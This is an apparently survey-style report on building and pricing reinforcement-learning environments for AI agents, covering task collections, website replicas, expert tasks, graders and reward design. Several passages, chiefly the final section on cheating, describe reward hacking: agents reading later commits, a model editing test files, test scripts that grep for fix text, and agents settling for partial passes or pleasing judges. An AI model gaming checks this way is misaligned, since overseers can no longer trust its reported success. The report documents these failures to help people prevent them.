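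The team had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol review all 14,601 tasks instead of running the expensive test of whether a strong model could solve each one. The model found only 7.7% of the tasks free of problems. In 76.4%, the grader was too weak to confirm that the agent had done the work, and in 10.9%, the answer was already in the container. The model then repaired what it could, which left 13,565 tasks. It did not review the repaired tasks again, so some faults may remain.

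Training on the repaired tasks improved Qwen3.5-9B more than training on the originals did, though the model evidently learned something even from badly flawed tasks. On Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier set, it scored 49.4% before training, 59.8% after training on the originals and 65.6% after training on the repaired tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revised version of the main benchmark, it scored 20.5% before training, 27.3% with the originals and 29.6% with the repaired tasks, and the difference between the last two is within the margin of error.

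On Terminal-Bench 2.0, training raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score from 21.0% to 33.0%. That is slightly above Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, at 29.8%, but well below GLM-5, a far larger open-weight model, at 52.4%. Qwen3.6-27B, which was stronger before training, improved only from 42.7% to 44.9%, and its score on version 2.1 of the benchmark hardly changed.

The run used eight machines with H100 GPUs for one to two days. With the usual eight GPUs per machine, that is about 1,500 to 3,100 GPU-hours, or $5,400 to $10,700. Ivison and colleagues ran the sandboxes on their own cluster, and estimate that a commercial service would have charged about $3,150 per run. That would add between 30% and 60% to the GPU bill, a much larger share than in the OpenSWE construction. The team does not report the cost of generating the tasks. Many runs collapsed after about 300 steps,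 and the team says that more reliable sandboxes could allow them to run smoothly for 1,000 steps instead.

An outside group may not need a leading commercial model to write its tasks. Ivison and colleagues repeated their process using Qwen3.5-9B to write, review and repair tasks, then trained the same model on the resulting 3,100 tasks. It scored 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, close to the 29.6% from the main collection. They suggest that inventing a task can be easier than solving it. Using an open-weight model to write tasks also avoids the risk of breaking a commercial developer's terms of service.

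### What a newcomer can download

Most groups can start without building anything. The collections in this table are all free.

| Collection | Tasks | Repositories | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,400 | 11 | Real Python issues |
| R2E-Gym (subset) | 4,600 | 10 | Python tasks generated from code changes |
| SWE-rebench | 21,300 | 3,500 | Real Python issues |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 3,617 | Real issues in 20 languages |
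| OpenSWE | 45,320 | 12,800 | Real Python issues |
| MEnvAgent's collection | 3,005 | 942 | Real issues in 10 languages |
| Endless Terminals | 3,255 | – | Terminal tasks written by a model |
| Tmax | 13,565 | – | Terminal tasks written by a model |

How much a group saves by downloading existing tasks depends on which pipeline it would otherwise have used. The Nebius run trained on 7,249 tasks. Building that many at OpenSWE's price of $19.66 per task would cost about $143,000, more than four times the estimated GPU cost of the DeepSWE run. With MEnvAgent and Kimi-K2, the model calls would cost about $2,100, but the group would also need people to run the pipeline and about 19,000 hours of building time. Downloading the tasks also lets the group spend its first weeks on the pilot and the training system.

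Ivison and colleagues also provide the best evidence on how much the choice of collection matters. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 13 collections with the same method. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the eight best results fell between 26.5% and 29.6%, with margins of error of nearly two points, so the ranking among them is uncertain. Endless Terminals came third with 28.4%, although it has less than a quarter as many tasks as Tmax. However, training on one collection lowered the model's score from 20.5% to 15.9%.

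Task collections with similar scores can differ in training cost. Gemini 3 Flash solved 92% of sampled Endless Terminals tasks on the first attempt, but only 49% of sampled Tmax tasks. As the model in training improved, every rollout passed in more and more of the Endless Terminals groups. By the end, the trainer had to generate seven times as many rollouts as it could use.

Downloaded tasks still need checking. Fu and colleagues found that the developer's own fix failed the tests in about 12% of SWE-rebench environments when run on their machines. A group should run the known fix in every environment before training and drop those where it fails. It should also remove tasks that appear in the benchmarks it plans to use. Where possible, it should cut off internet access so that an agent can't download the repaired code. Fu and colleagues removed rollouts that contained the command to download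 it.

SWE-rebench V2 includes labels that help with selecting tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues had seven models attempt 300 tasks and studied the failures. Some tests required a function name that the issue never mentioned, and some issues depended on a web page that the agent could not open. A model then labelled every task in the collection for such problems. In a small check that allowed three attempts per task, GLM-4.7 solved 34% of the tasks labelled clean and 6% of those labelled faulty.

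The team also released more than 120,000 tasks with descriptions that a model wrote from the pull requests. These come with installation instructions, and users have to build the containers themselves. In a check of 509 descriptions made the same way, 23% revealed some detail of the solution, though only 2.4% revealed the solution outright.

None of these collections contains work that would take a person days. The median fix in SWE-rebench V2 changes 34 lines in three files, and 90% change at most 181 lines. The most intricate Tmax tasks need 30 to 60 commands. Alibaba's whole-repository tasks are far longer, and their slowest rollouts took four hours or more.

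The software tasks also run in a single container, which excludes programs that depend on separate databases, message queues or other servers. Some Tmax tasks have several cooperating services, but a model wrote those services for the tasks. Ivison and colleagues also expect their method to struggle with large codebases.

Almost all the graders are automatic tests, which can show that a bug is gone but not whether the new code is easy to read or maintain. A few of the Tmax graders measure speed or accuracy. Badertdinov and colleagues plan to add tasks with several services and rewards for speed and memory use. Until such tasks are available, a group that wants to train those skills will have to build its own environments or pay someone else to.

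## Building websites, office applications and expert-written tasks

To train an agent to book hotels or file expense reports, a group has to find or build the application, the tasks and the graders. Bug fixes on GitHub often come with tests, but nobody publishes a large archive of bookings or expense reports with a program that checks each one. A language model can generate a small working website for about $2, while a faithful copy of the office-messaging program Slack can cost about $300,000.

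### Problems with live websites

Real websites are free to visit, but many block agents. *WebHarbor* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that bot detection stopped about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark that uses more than 100 live sites. In WebVoyager, an older benchmark, 22% of the tasks were out of date because the sites had changed. Some companies block agents by policy. Barber and Denain note that Amazon keeps most AI agents off its site and has sued the search company Perplexity over its shopping agent.

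An agent that practises buying things on a live site places real orders. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) adds that the agent may interfere with other users or break the site's rules. A live site also can't be reset, so if one rollout books the last free room, the rest of its group faces a different task and GRPO can no longer compare them fairly. The grader has access to the site's pages but not its database, so it can't reliably tell whether some actions worked.

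Live sites are also slow. *WEBLICA* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), a project at Apple, served websites from its own machines and skipped the animations. This cut the delay after each action from about 1.5 seconds to 0.15 or less and made RL 30–40% faster overall.

Training on live sites can still work. The OpenWebRL project trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,102 tasks across 704 live websites, and its average score on Online-Mind2Web and WebVoyager rose from 53.6% to 70.6%. But live-site tasks mostly involve looking things up, and rarely require an agent to log in, pay or change an account, jobs that many users would want to hand over.

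### What a replica needs

A replica of a website needs a database that records what the agent does, a quick way to restore the starting state, tasks that the site supports, and an end state that a program can check. It can leave out most of the original site. For example, a replica of Amazon doesn't need the whole catalogue if the tasks involve only twenty kinds of headphones.

In one task from Chae and colleagues, the agent must sort apartments in Columbus, Ohio, by price and report the name and minimum price of the first one. The grader runs the same search directly on the replica's database, finds "Reed-Hill Apartments", and checks that the agent's answer contains that name. When a task requires the agent to change something, such as an address or an order, the grader can look up the new value in the database.

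The task also has to be hard to pass by luck. The WebHarbor instructions call for at least five near misses per task, which are items that meet all but one of the request's conditions, such as the price or the colour. Without them, an agent could succeed by clicking on the only search result. Each WebHarbor site keeps its data in a small file, so a reset takes about seven seconds on average and a check about four.

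### Commissioned and generated prices

Barber and Denain's interviews, published in early 2026, are probably the best public evidence on what buyers pay. Their figure for an ordinary website replica comes from *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. *INFINITEWEB* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheap alternative, a system that generates whole websites.

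| Item | Price | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned task | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 | A task and its grader |
| Commissioned website replica | About $20,000 | A working copy of the interface |
| Close copy of a product like Slack | About $300,000 | One interviewee's figure |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price | No other customer gets the same tasks |
| InfiniteWeb site | $1.93 and 20 minutes | Model calls only |
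| Site recreated by Chae and colleagues | $3.60 and 84 minutes | Construction, debugging and about 50 tasks |

The lower end of the commissioned range is close to the cost of ordinary labour. People spent about 1,800 hours building the 369 desktop tasks in the OSWorld benchmark by hand, or just under five hours per task. At an assumed wage of $50 per hour, that is about $240 per task.

A costly application can be reasonable value if it supports many tasks. Barber and Denain report that one copy of an office program may support hundreds. A $300,000 copy of Slack used for 500 tasks adds $600 to the price of each.

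InfiniteWeb keeps its costs low by starting from the tasks, so that only the functions they use have to work. A model receives a short description, such as "online bookstore", and a screenshot of a real site as a style guide. It invents tasks for the new site and works out what data and functions they need. It then writes tests along with the code and repairs the code until the tests pass.

The published price of a generated site is too low, because some attempts fail. Chae and colleagues could not get 39 of 136 sites to work. In a check of about 30 tasks, the grader gave the right verdict on 76%. If the failed sites cost as much as the others, a task with a correct grader costs about 13 cents:

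$$\frac{\$3.60 \times 136/97}{49.5 \times 0.76} \approx \$0.13$$

That is still about 1,500 times cheaper than a $200 task, although somebody has to find out which graders are wrong.

### What the higher price buys

A commissioned site should at least work, unlike many generated ones. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined 500 sites straight from a language model and found that only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed. A typical site had 12 defects, such as a missing button or a product that cost $49 on one page and $59 on another. A lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many website clones are too buggy to be useful.

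Most of these defects can be repaired quickly. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues used fixed rules and four model-based checkers to find faults and fix them in order of importance. This raised the share of feasible tasks to 94.8% and took 18 minutes per site. The rules alone raised it only to 53.2%, because they can detect a broken link but not a missing checkout step.

People found other faults in a pilot study of 26 WebHarbor sites built by coding agents. Thirteen sites had visual defects, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had buttons or other features that did little or nothing. Volunteers therefore compared each site with the original, carried out every task, and reported the faults to the coding agents. Each site needed two or three rounds of review, and each round took one to two hours.

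At $50 per hour, that review would cost about $190 per site. This excludes the time spent guiding the coding agents, which the team did not measure. But even if all 57 volunteers had worked five hours a week for the whole five months, their time would come to about $2,000 per site, a tenth of the $20,000 commissioned price. The rest presumably pays for hand-written code, the seller's margin and often exclusivity. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel described sellers who had hired overseas developers to copy sites such as DoorDash. Better coding agents may have lowered the price since then.

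A university laboratory has no reason to pay for exclusivity, which matters to a company that wants its model to beat its rivals' models. If the $20,000 price is for an exclusive sale, a shared copy of the same site might cost $4,000 to $5,000.

### Whether the training carries over to real sites

All but one of these projects tested their agents on live websites, and every agent they tested there improved.

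| Project | How the sites are made | Training | Live-site score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | A model generates them from a description and a style guide | RL on 600 tasks, 7B model | 23.0% → 28.7% |
| Chae and colleagues | A coding agent copies real sites | Imitation of the model's own successes, 3B and 4B models | 11.4% → 24.6% and 13.2% → 20.5% |
| Kar and colleagues | Recordings of real sites, and invented sites from a coding agent | Imitation, then RL, 8B model | 24.8% → 35.6% |
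| Zhang, Cheng and colleagues | A model generates them, then software checks and repairs them | RL, tiny model | Not tested |
| *WebHarbor* | Coding agents rebuild real sites and people check them | RL, 4B model | 53.6% → 75.8% |

The projects used different step limits and sets of tasks, so their final scores are not comparable, and the gain within each row is a better guide. For example, the open-weight model UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 23.0% on Online-Mind2Web in the InfiniteWeb tests and 31.3% in the results that the Apple and WebHarbor teams cite.

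The Apple project offers the best evidence on how much realism matters. Kar and colleagues recorded the traffic of real websites and played it back, which preserves a site's exact appearance but covers only what was recorded. They also had a coding agent invent 2,810 sites, each with a random subject and visual style, and set aside 2,560 of them for training, with 44,227 tasks. Agents trained only on the invented sites scored 39.2% on Online-Mind2Web, compared with 35.3% for agents trained only on recordings. They also did better on a second live benchmark and slightly worse on a third, which covers shopping. In early attempts, mixing the two kinds of site didn't improve results further. For this sort of training, variety and working controls seem to matter more than looking exactly like a real site.

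With a small Llama model, the sites recreated by Chae and colleagues did little better than free public data. The sites raised the model's score by 13.2 points, and an existing public collection of agent data raised it by 12.7, though they attribute the second gain partly to overlap between that collection and the benchmark. With a Qwen model, the recreated sites raised the score by 7.3 points and the public collection lowered it slightly. They didn't try RL, where their graders' errors would probably do more harm.

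Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tested their agent on WebShop, a simulated shop not used in training. It scored 29.6% after training on raw generated sites and 37.2% after training on repaired ones. Adding partial credit for intermediate steps raised the latter score to 43.8%. The agent has under 10 million parameters and picks from a list of the page's elements, so the size of the effect may be very different for a language model that reads screenshots.

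WebHarbor reports the strongest result. The team started with the same partly trained model as OpenWebRL and used the same training method, but trained on 2,288 tasks across 123 replica websites instead of on live sites. The resulting agent averaged 75.8% on the two live benchmarks, compared with 70.6% for the agent trained on live sites. However, the 70.6% comes from OpenWebRL's own report, so the two teams tested their agents at different times on websites that keep changing.

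Other WebHarbor results are weaker. On WebArena, an independent set of self-hosted sites, the agent improved by only 2.7 points. On WebHarbor's own test tasks, its score rose from 35.5% to 41.5% when a model judged the answers, but only from 29.1% to 30.0% when scripts graded them. The team had also used a judging model's verdicts as the training reward, so part of the larger gain may come from answers that satisfy such judges without being correct. Nobody trained the same agent on the unchecked sites, so the experiment can't show what the volunteers' checking contributed.

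### Office applications

Practice on websites teaches some office skills but not others. After training on InfiniteWeb's sites, UI-TARS-1.5-7B improved from 24.5% to 31.4% on OSWorld, which tests desktop programs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the trained agent gave up less often and finished more of its tasks. Asked to install Spotify, for example, the original agent stopped at the search results, while the trained one clicked "Install" and entered the password. The agent's score on word-processing tasks rose from 39.1% to 47.8%, but its spreadsheet score rose only from 11.7% to 12.8%, and its presentation score hardly changed. A group that wants an agent to build financial models in a spreadsheet will need to train it on spreadsheet tasks.

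An outside group may not need a replica of an office application, because free programs such as LibreOffice already run offline and save their work in files that a grader can read. Kourabi and Patel describe a company, HUD, whose tools put an existing program in a container and translate the agent's clicks and typing into actions. This approach doesn't work for Salesforce or Slack, which run on their owners' servers, so most of the expensive replicas are copies of products like these. Vendors also combine several replicas. For example, an agent might be halfway through a programming task when a simulated colleague asks for a change on Slack.

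Tasks can also be too hard for the model being trained. UI-TARS completed only 7.4% of the InfiniteWeb tasks. When it attempted 4,000 of them four times each, its pass-or-fail scores varied between attempts on only 174 tasks. Partial credit raised that number to 767, but more than 80% of the tasks still gave the agent nothing to learn from.

### Tasks that need an expert

Professional work is harder to simulate because the software is only a small part of the task. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026, *Fortune*) describes a benchmark from Halluminate, a start-up that builds training environments for financial work. In one task, the agent has to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails in nine threads and four sets of meeting notes. The terms of the deal change along the way, so the agent has to find the latest instructions and change only the clauses they affect.

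An expert-written task consists of an instruction, documents, tools, a reference solution and usually a rubric, which lists the points a good answer must satisfy. Kourabi and Patel report that hired experts design the tasks, write the solutions and specify the scoring, usually under contracts of at least three months. Engineers build only the surrounding software.

A language model can write 160 plausible files, but the files have to agree on every name, date and amount except where the task calls for a discrepancy. Models already have trouble keeping one product's price the same on two web pages. The right answer also depends on professional convention, so a program can't check whether a lawyer would accept a clause the way it checks a database for an order. If the model hasn't learned a convention, it will leave it out of both the task and the rubric, and no automatic test will catch the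 omission. Real documents would help, but they are usually confidential. Halluminate says it based its 88 tasks on anonymised private-equity deals and had practising professionals write and review them.

Checking the tasks also takes experts. If a model fails every attempt, the task may be hard or impossible, and the surest way to find out is to have a second expert solve it without seeing the answer. People in the industry told Barber and Denain that experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage, partly because some of them hand the work to a language model. Some companies now have models write the rubrics, but in early 2026 people still wrote most of them.

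These tasks may be too difficult for an outside group's model, as well as too expensive. The best of seven leading models averaged 51% on Halluminate's benchmark, and a small open-weight model would probably score much lower. Barber and Denain's interviewees want a solve rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A group should therefore ask for a sample and run its own model on it before buying.

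The total cost depends heavily on the number of tasks. The AppWorld run used only 90 training tasks, which would cost $18,000 to $180,000 at the prices charged for commissioned tasks, compared with about $9,400 for the GPUs. The Nebius run's 7,249 tasks would cost at least $1.4 million.

### Who sells and who buys

Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies that sold environments in January 2026. Most had fewer than 20 employees, one to three customers, and exclusive contracts. The main buyers were the large AI developers. OpenAI had spent several million dollars on hundreds of website replicas at $20,000 each, and Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic worked with more than a dozen vendors. They also think the data company Surge sells to Moonshot and Z.ai, Chinese developers that publish open-weight models. If so, an outside group that downloads one of those models already benefits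 from some of the expensive environments.

Investors have since put more money into the sellers. Halluminate raised $30 million in October 2026. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, says that four of the top five closed-model developers in the US are paying customers, that annualised revenue is in the mid-eight figures (tens of millions of dollars), and that the company is profitable. Bespoke Labs, which builds simulated firms with code, support tickets, email and Slack threads, raised $40 million (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Its backers include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor, a data company with its own collection of 1,928 expert tasks, agreed in July to buy Deeptune, another maker of simulated workplaces.

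These companies have little reason to pursue small customers. Barber and Denain heard of contracts worth $300,000 to $500,000, and others worth millions of dollars per quarter. Wu told Shao that customers other than the leading developers are not a priority for now. Some established data suppliers may be easier to approach. iMerit's *Environments and Training Data for RL Gyms*, for instance, advertises packs of simulated data, expert-written tasks, variants of those tasks and rubrics.

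An outside group also has less need for the newest environments. Wu estimates that Halluminate has to double the complexity of its environments every six to eight months to keep them useful for the best models. A group with a weaker model can use tasks that have become too easy for those models. GPT-6 Astra already passes 87% of WebHarbor's test tasks by the scripted graders, but the trained 4-billion-parameter agent passes only 30%, so such tasks are still useful for training it.

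### What to download, build or buy

| Need | Free | Build | Buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary website tasks | WebHarbor's 153 sites and 3,518 tasks, or InfiniteWeb's code and sites | A few dollars per site in model calls, plus several hours of checking | About $20,000 per replica |
| Office programs | LibreOffice and similar software in a container | Tasks and graders for that software | Up to about $300,000 for a close copy of a complex product |
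| Professional tasks | Few, and rarely in the right field | Possible with an expert on the team | $200–$2,000 per task, probably with a large minimum order |

For website tasks, the obvious first step is to download existing sites, then generate others for any missing skills. For professional tasks, groups that already employ the experts are best placed. A hospital or an accounting firm could have its own staff write 100 tasks based on work they know well. At ten hours per task, including a second person's check, and an assumed $100 per hour, the tasks would cost about $100,000. This would save little or nothing compared with commissioning them, but the group could match the tasks to its own work and its model's ability.

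Copies of real websites also carry a legal risk. The WebHarbor team warns that other companies may own rights in the designs, trademarks and images, and intends its sites for research, not for building commercial copies. Chae and colleagues advise developers to copy only sites whose owners have agreed. A start-up that plans to sell its agent would be safer with invented sites, and the Apple results suggest it would lose little by using them.

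## Designing rewards and checking that they measure success

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior the tasks' graders reward, whether a group downloads, builds or buys those tasks. Most graders cost little to run, so finding out where they go wrong is the larger expense.

### Pass-or-fail tests

Most software tasks reuse the tests that came with the original fix, so nobody has to write new ones, and running them takes little processor time. But the developers wrote those tests to confirm one fix, not to judge others, so some tests accept wrong fixes and some reject correct ones.

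In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how often the tests in SWE-bench Verified accept wrong fixes. They had a model write extra tests for code that the correct fix affects but the existing tests miss. The model then wrote plausible but wrong fixes, and added more tests to reject any that still passed. The top 30 agents had produced 11,041 fixes that passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of these (19.8%), and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

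Some of those rejections are debatable. In one task, Django has to pass a database password to another program, and 25 of the agents' fixes fail if the password is a number instead of text. The original tests tried only text, but the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numbers either. They inspected all 500 tasks by hand, found 53 whose new tests wrongly required details of the original fix, and corrected those tests. Excluding those 53 tasks lowers the share of rejected fixes, but only to 15%.

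Strengthening the tests cost $4.98 per strengthened task. About half the tasks ended up with stronger tests, so a group can expect to pay about $2.50 for each task it processes, or about $18,000 for the 7,249 tasks in the Nebius run. That excludes the cost of checking whether the new tests are too strict.

The original tests can also be too strict. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a task in which a date field crashes when it receives an enormous year. The issue requires only that the crash stop, but the test accepts only the exact text "0-0-0". Aggarwal and Hu had two language models compare each task's description with its tests, and counted a test suite as too strict only if both models did. This method flagged 23% of the test suites in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in the harder SWE-bench Pro. On tasks with known answers, it caught 89% of the overly strict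 test suites and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

They then had a model loosen the flagged tests, and 61% of 2,186 previously failed fixes passed. That figure probably overstates the problem. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed fixes also passed, so loosening must let some wrong fixes through. Still, automatically built training collections may well have more of these faults than SWE-bench Verified, which people had already screened for them.

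Weak tests do the most damage on hard tasks. If the model truly solves a task with probability *p*, and a wrong attempt passes with probability *f*, then

$$\text{share of passes that are correct} = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

Suppose the reward check passes 5% of wrong attempts. If the model solves a task half the time, 95% of the passing attempts are correct, but if it solves the task only 2% of the time, 29% are correct and training mostly rewards mistakes.

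### Comparing end states

For office and web tasks, the grader usually checks the final state of a database or file, which is quick and easy if the group controls the application. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that checking gets expensive otherwise because each new application needs its own code to read its internal state, and updates can break that code. Expected answers can also go out of date, as with the live-website tasks.

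A fixed rule can't list every acceptable result either. Wan and colleagues compared rules with a judging model on about 1,000 attempts at computer tasks. The two disagreed on 71 attempts, and people who reviewed those without knowing which verdict came from which sided with the model more often. So the rules were wrong on at least 3% or 4% of attempts.

Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, give examples of what else can go wrong:

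- One task required the agent to compute a route with a C++ program. The program never finished, so the agent wrote the answer with a Python script, which the instructions forbade. The grader checked that the C++ program existed and that the answer was correct, and gave full reward.
- Another asked for a probability. The correct answer was 0.664799, but the grader expected 0.664815 and rejected it.
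- In a third, the agent had to imitate an existing program that compares software versions. That program was broken and reported success for every input, so the agent wrote one that did the same and passed.

### Rubrics and judging models

A research summary or a revised contract has no single correct end state, but a language model can judge such work against a rubric. As *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out, the group pays for the rubric once but for the judge at every training step. It therefore makes sense to have an expert or a strong model write the rubric and to use a cheaper model as the judge.

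Judging short answers costs almost nothing. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that two models scored 6,400 rollouts on health questions for $4.46, including $0.99 for the cheaper judge. An agent's rollout is much longer, so judging it costs more. Reading 100,000 rollouts of 50,000 tokens each, or five billion tokens in total, would cost $750 with a small commercial model at an assumed $0.15 per million tokens. With a large model at $3 per million, it would cost $15,000, nearly half the estimated GPU cost of the DeepSWE run.

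A judge model's rate limit can be a bigger obstacle than its price. The judge in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) accepted 200 requests per minute. Suppose a group with that limit has to score 512 rollouts per step, as in NVIDIA's software-repair runs, against a rubric with eight criteria. Sending one request per criterion would take 4,096 requests and 20 minutes, as long as the training step. Checking four criteria per request, as *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) does, would cut this to five minutes. If 64 GPUs sat idle for those five minutes in each of 200 steps, the idle time would cost about $3,700.

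Asynchronous training hides much of the wait for the judge because rollouts finish at different times, but average demand must still stay below the judge service's limit. *RubricEM* (2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent, needed 256 requests per batch to score rollouts and 32 more to write rubrics. The service's limit slowed the run, which took 10,368 H100 GPU-hours, or about $36,000 at $3.49 per hour. A group should therefore test the judge at full load before renting GPUs.

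A group can reduce the load by having a cheap model score everything and sending only the uncertain cases to the strong judge. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge*, this cut the number of requests per batch from 1,536 to between 92 and 276. The group can also run an open-weight judge on its own GPUs, which removes the rate limit but takes hardware away from training. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) added one GPU for a judge to the four used for training, and the run took 11.7 hours instead of 8.8. The paper describes this as a 33% increase in time, but the group pays for GPU-hours, which increased by 66%.

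A smaller judge can cut judging time without making the trained model worse. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaced an 8-billion-parameter judge with a scorer built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Judging time fell from 25 hours to 2.3, and the model trained with the scorer reached 0.643, against 0.594 with the larger judge. The labels for training the scorer cost $2.43. But the scorer graded single answers to science questions, not long rollouts full of tool output.

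Long rollouts are harder to judge because the decisive evidence may be in one screenshot out of a hundred. Wan and colleagues found that judges became less accurate as they read more screenshots at once. Their judge, SeekJudge, turns the rollout into a text timeline and then looks up individual screenshots. It writes the timeline while the agent is still working, so judging delays training less.

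Agents trained with SeekJudge as the grader did slightly better than agents trained with the usual rules. Average success on held-out tasks was 28.0% against 22.9% for one model and 31.6% against 30.2% for another, even though the rules graded the final tests. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because each of the three areas had only 12 to 24 training tasks. Training the second model with either of two older judges gave results about five points worse than training with the rules, so a group can't assume that every judge will work.

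Even SeekJudge makes many mistakes. On a benchmark of deliberately difficult cases, 31% of the attempts it passed were failures according to human labels. The trained agent may also learn to get the judge's approval without completing the task, as may have happened in the WebHarbor project. Discarding rollouts on which two judges disagree can help, and *Judging the Judges* reports better results from doing so.

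### Partial credit and long tasks

Partial credit, such as a reward for each test passed, costs nothing extra if the task already has several tests. Otherwise somebody has to define the milestones, or a judge has to read every step.

Partial credit helps most when complete successes are rare, as on InfiniteWeb's generated sites. But it can also teach an agent to settle for partial success. Yao and colleagues tried a reward equal to half the fraction of tests passed, plus 0.5 for passing all of them. Training scores rose while scores on outside benchmarks fell, and rollouts became shorter. The agents had learned to pass a few of the tests and declare the task finished.

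GRPO makes this worse because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which magnifies small differences. If eight rollouts all fail a task with five tests, but one passes three tests and the others pass one each, the best rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single complete success among seven total failures. Leaving out the division, as Cursor does, avoids the problem.

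Partial credit was only one cause of the failure. Yao and colleagues hadn't yet removed faulty tasks, and the model had been trained on a narrow set of examples before RL. When they started RL from a model trained on a broader set of examples, scores improved both with and without partial credit.

The team also tried rewarding good working habits. Successful agents tended to check their work before finishing, so the team gave a bonus for checking. The agents checked more often but solved no more tasks. A small penalty for repeating nearly the same command with nearly the same result did improve scores. A habit that accompanies success doesn't necessarily cause it, so a group should test each such reward separately.

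Other projects have trained agents on fairly long tasks without intermediate rewards. The AppWorld run made its large gains with a limit of 50 turns and a reward only for the outcome. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a project at Alibaba, allowed up to 200 turns with only a pass-or-fail reward. A model with 30 billion parameters improved from about 32% to 42% on a benchmark of bug fixes in several programming languages.

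Intermediate rewards therefore aren't necessary for tasks of up to about 200 turns if the model sometimes succeeds. Neither project started with a model that almost never succeeded, and neither trained on work that takes a person days, where intermediate rewards may matter more. An outside group should probably begin with pass-or-fail rewards. If the model succeeds on too few tasks, the group can add easier tasks or more imitation learning before it tries partial credit. Even then, it should measure progress by complete successes.

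### Finding tasks of the right difficulty

How often the model succeeds also determines which tasks are worth training on. Besides the minimum of one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, one of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested an upper limit, dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

The simplest way to sort 1,000 tasks is to run each one 64 or 128 times, which takes 64,000 or 128,000 rollouts. The group can use fewer rollouts by first running each task eight times. It keeps tasks with one to five successes and sets aside those with six or more. It then reruns only the tasks with no successes, stopping each one at its first success or after 64 total attempts.

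The saving depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose the model never solves 300 of them, solves 200 of them 3% of the time, 300 of them 30% of the time, and 200 of them 90% of the time. The first round takes 8,000 rollouts and leaves about 474 tasks without a success. The second round takes about 21,000 more, for a total of about 29,000.

The table's prices for these plans are based on three training runs. Yao and colleagues completed 400 steps, each with 32 tasks and 8 rollouts per task, in about 60 hours on 8 H200s, which comes to 1.6 cents per rollout. The AppWorld run cost 3.6 cents per rollout and DeepSWE about 31 cents. Trial rollouts should cost somewhat less because they need no weight updates.

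| Plan for 1,000 tasks | Rollouts | Short terminal tasks | AppWorld | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 attempts each | 64,000 | $1,000 | $2,300 | $20,000 |
| 128 attempts each | 128,000 | $2,100 | $4,600 | $40,000 |
| 8 each, then up to 64 | 29,000 | $500 | $1,050 | $9,100 |

Two thirds of the rollouts in the cheapest plan go to the 300 tasks that the model never solves. Testing the tasks on a stronger model first can identify many of these so that they can be removed before training. Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 attempt each task twice and dropped the ones it failed both times. This kind of filtering can also be expensive, and OpenSWE's sampling bill was $576,000.

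None of these plans is exact. A task with a true solve rate of 2% has a 27% chance of producing no success in 64 attempts, and an 8% chance in 128, so it can look impossible. Weak tests can also make an impossible task look well suited to training, because if 5% of wrong attempts pass, its apparent solve rate is 5%. Someone should therefore read a few of the successes on any task the model rarely solves.

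The upper limit on solve rate matters less for a team with few tasks. At a solve rate of 70%, 94% of groups of eight attempts still contain both passes and failures, so the model can learn from them. At 90%, that falls to 57%. Large developers may drop tasks at 70% because they have plenty of harder ones, but a small team can reasonably keep them longer.

Measured solve rates also go out of date as the model improves. One interviewee recommended including some tasks that the model can't solve yet, because it may learn to solve them later. Training produces a new solve rate for every task it uses, so a group needs extra trials only for the tasks it has set aside.

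### How models cheat

Reward hacking often exploits something the designer forgot to remove. A code repository normally includes its history, and if the copy in the sandbox includes later changes, the agent can look up the commit (the saved change) that fixed the bug. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees cited this as an example of cheating. An agent may also change the tests. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, edited test files so that the tests would pass.

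The model that builds a task can cheat too. Chen and colleagues at Alibaba asked models to write a test script that fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code. Some scripts searched the source files for the text of the fix, which is present only after the repair, and never ran the program. An agent trained on such a task might earn the reward by pasting that text into a file, even if the program still didn't work.

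The Alibaba team tested this on 320 code changes:

| Model building the task | Apparent success | Success without cheating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.6% | 75.6% | 10.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 77.8% | 7.2 points |
| Alibaba's specially trained model | 82.5% | 78.4% | 4.1 points |

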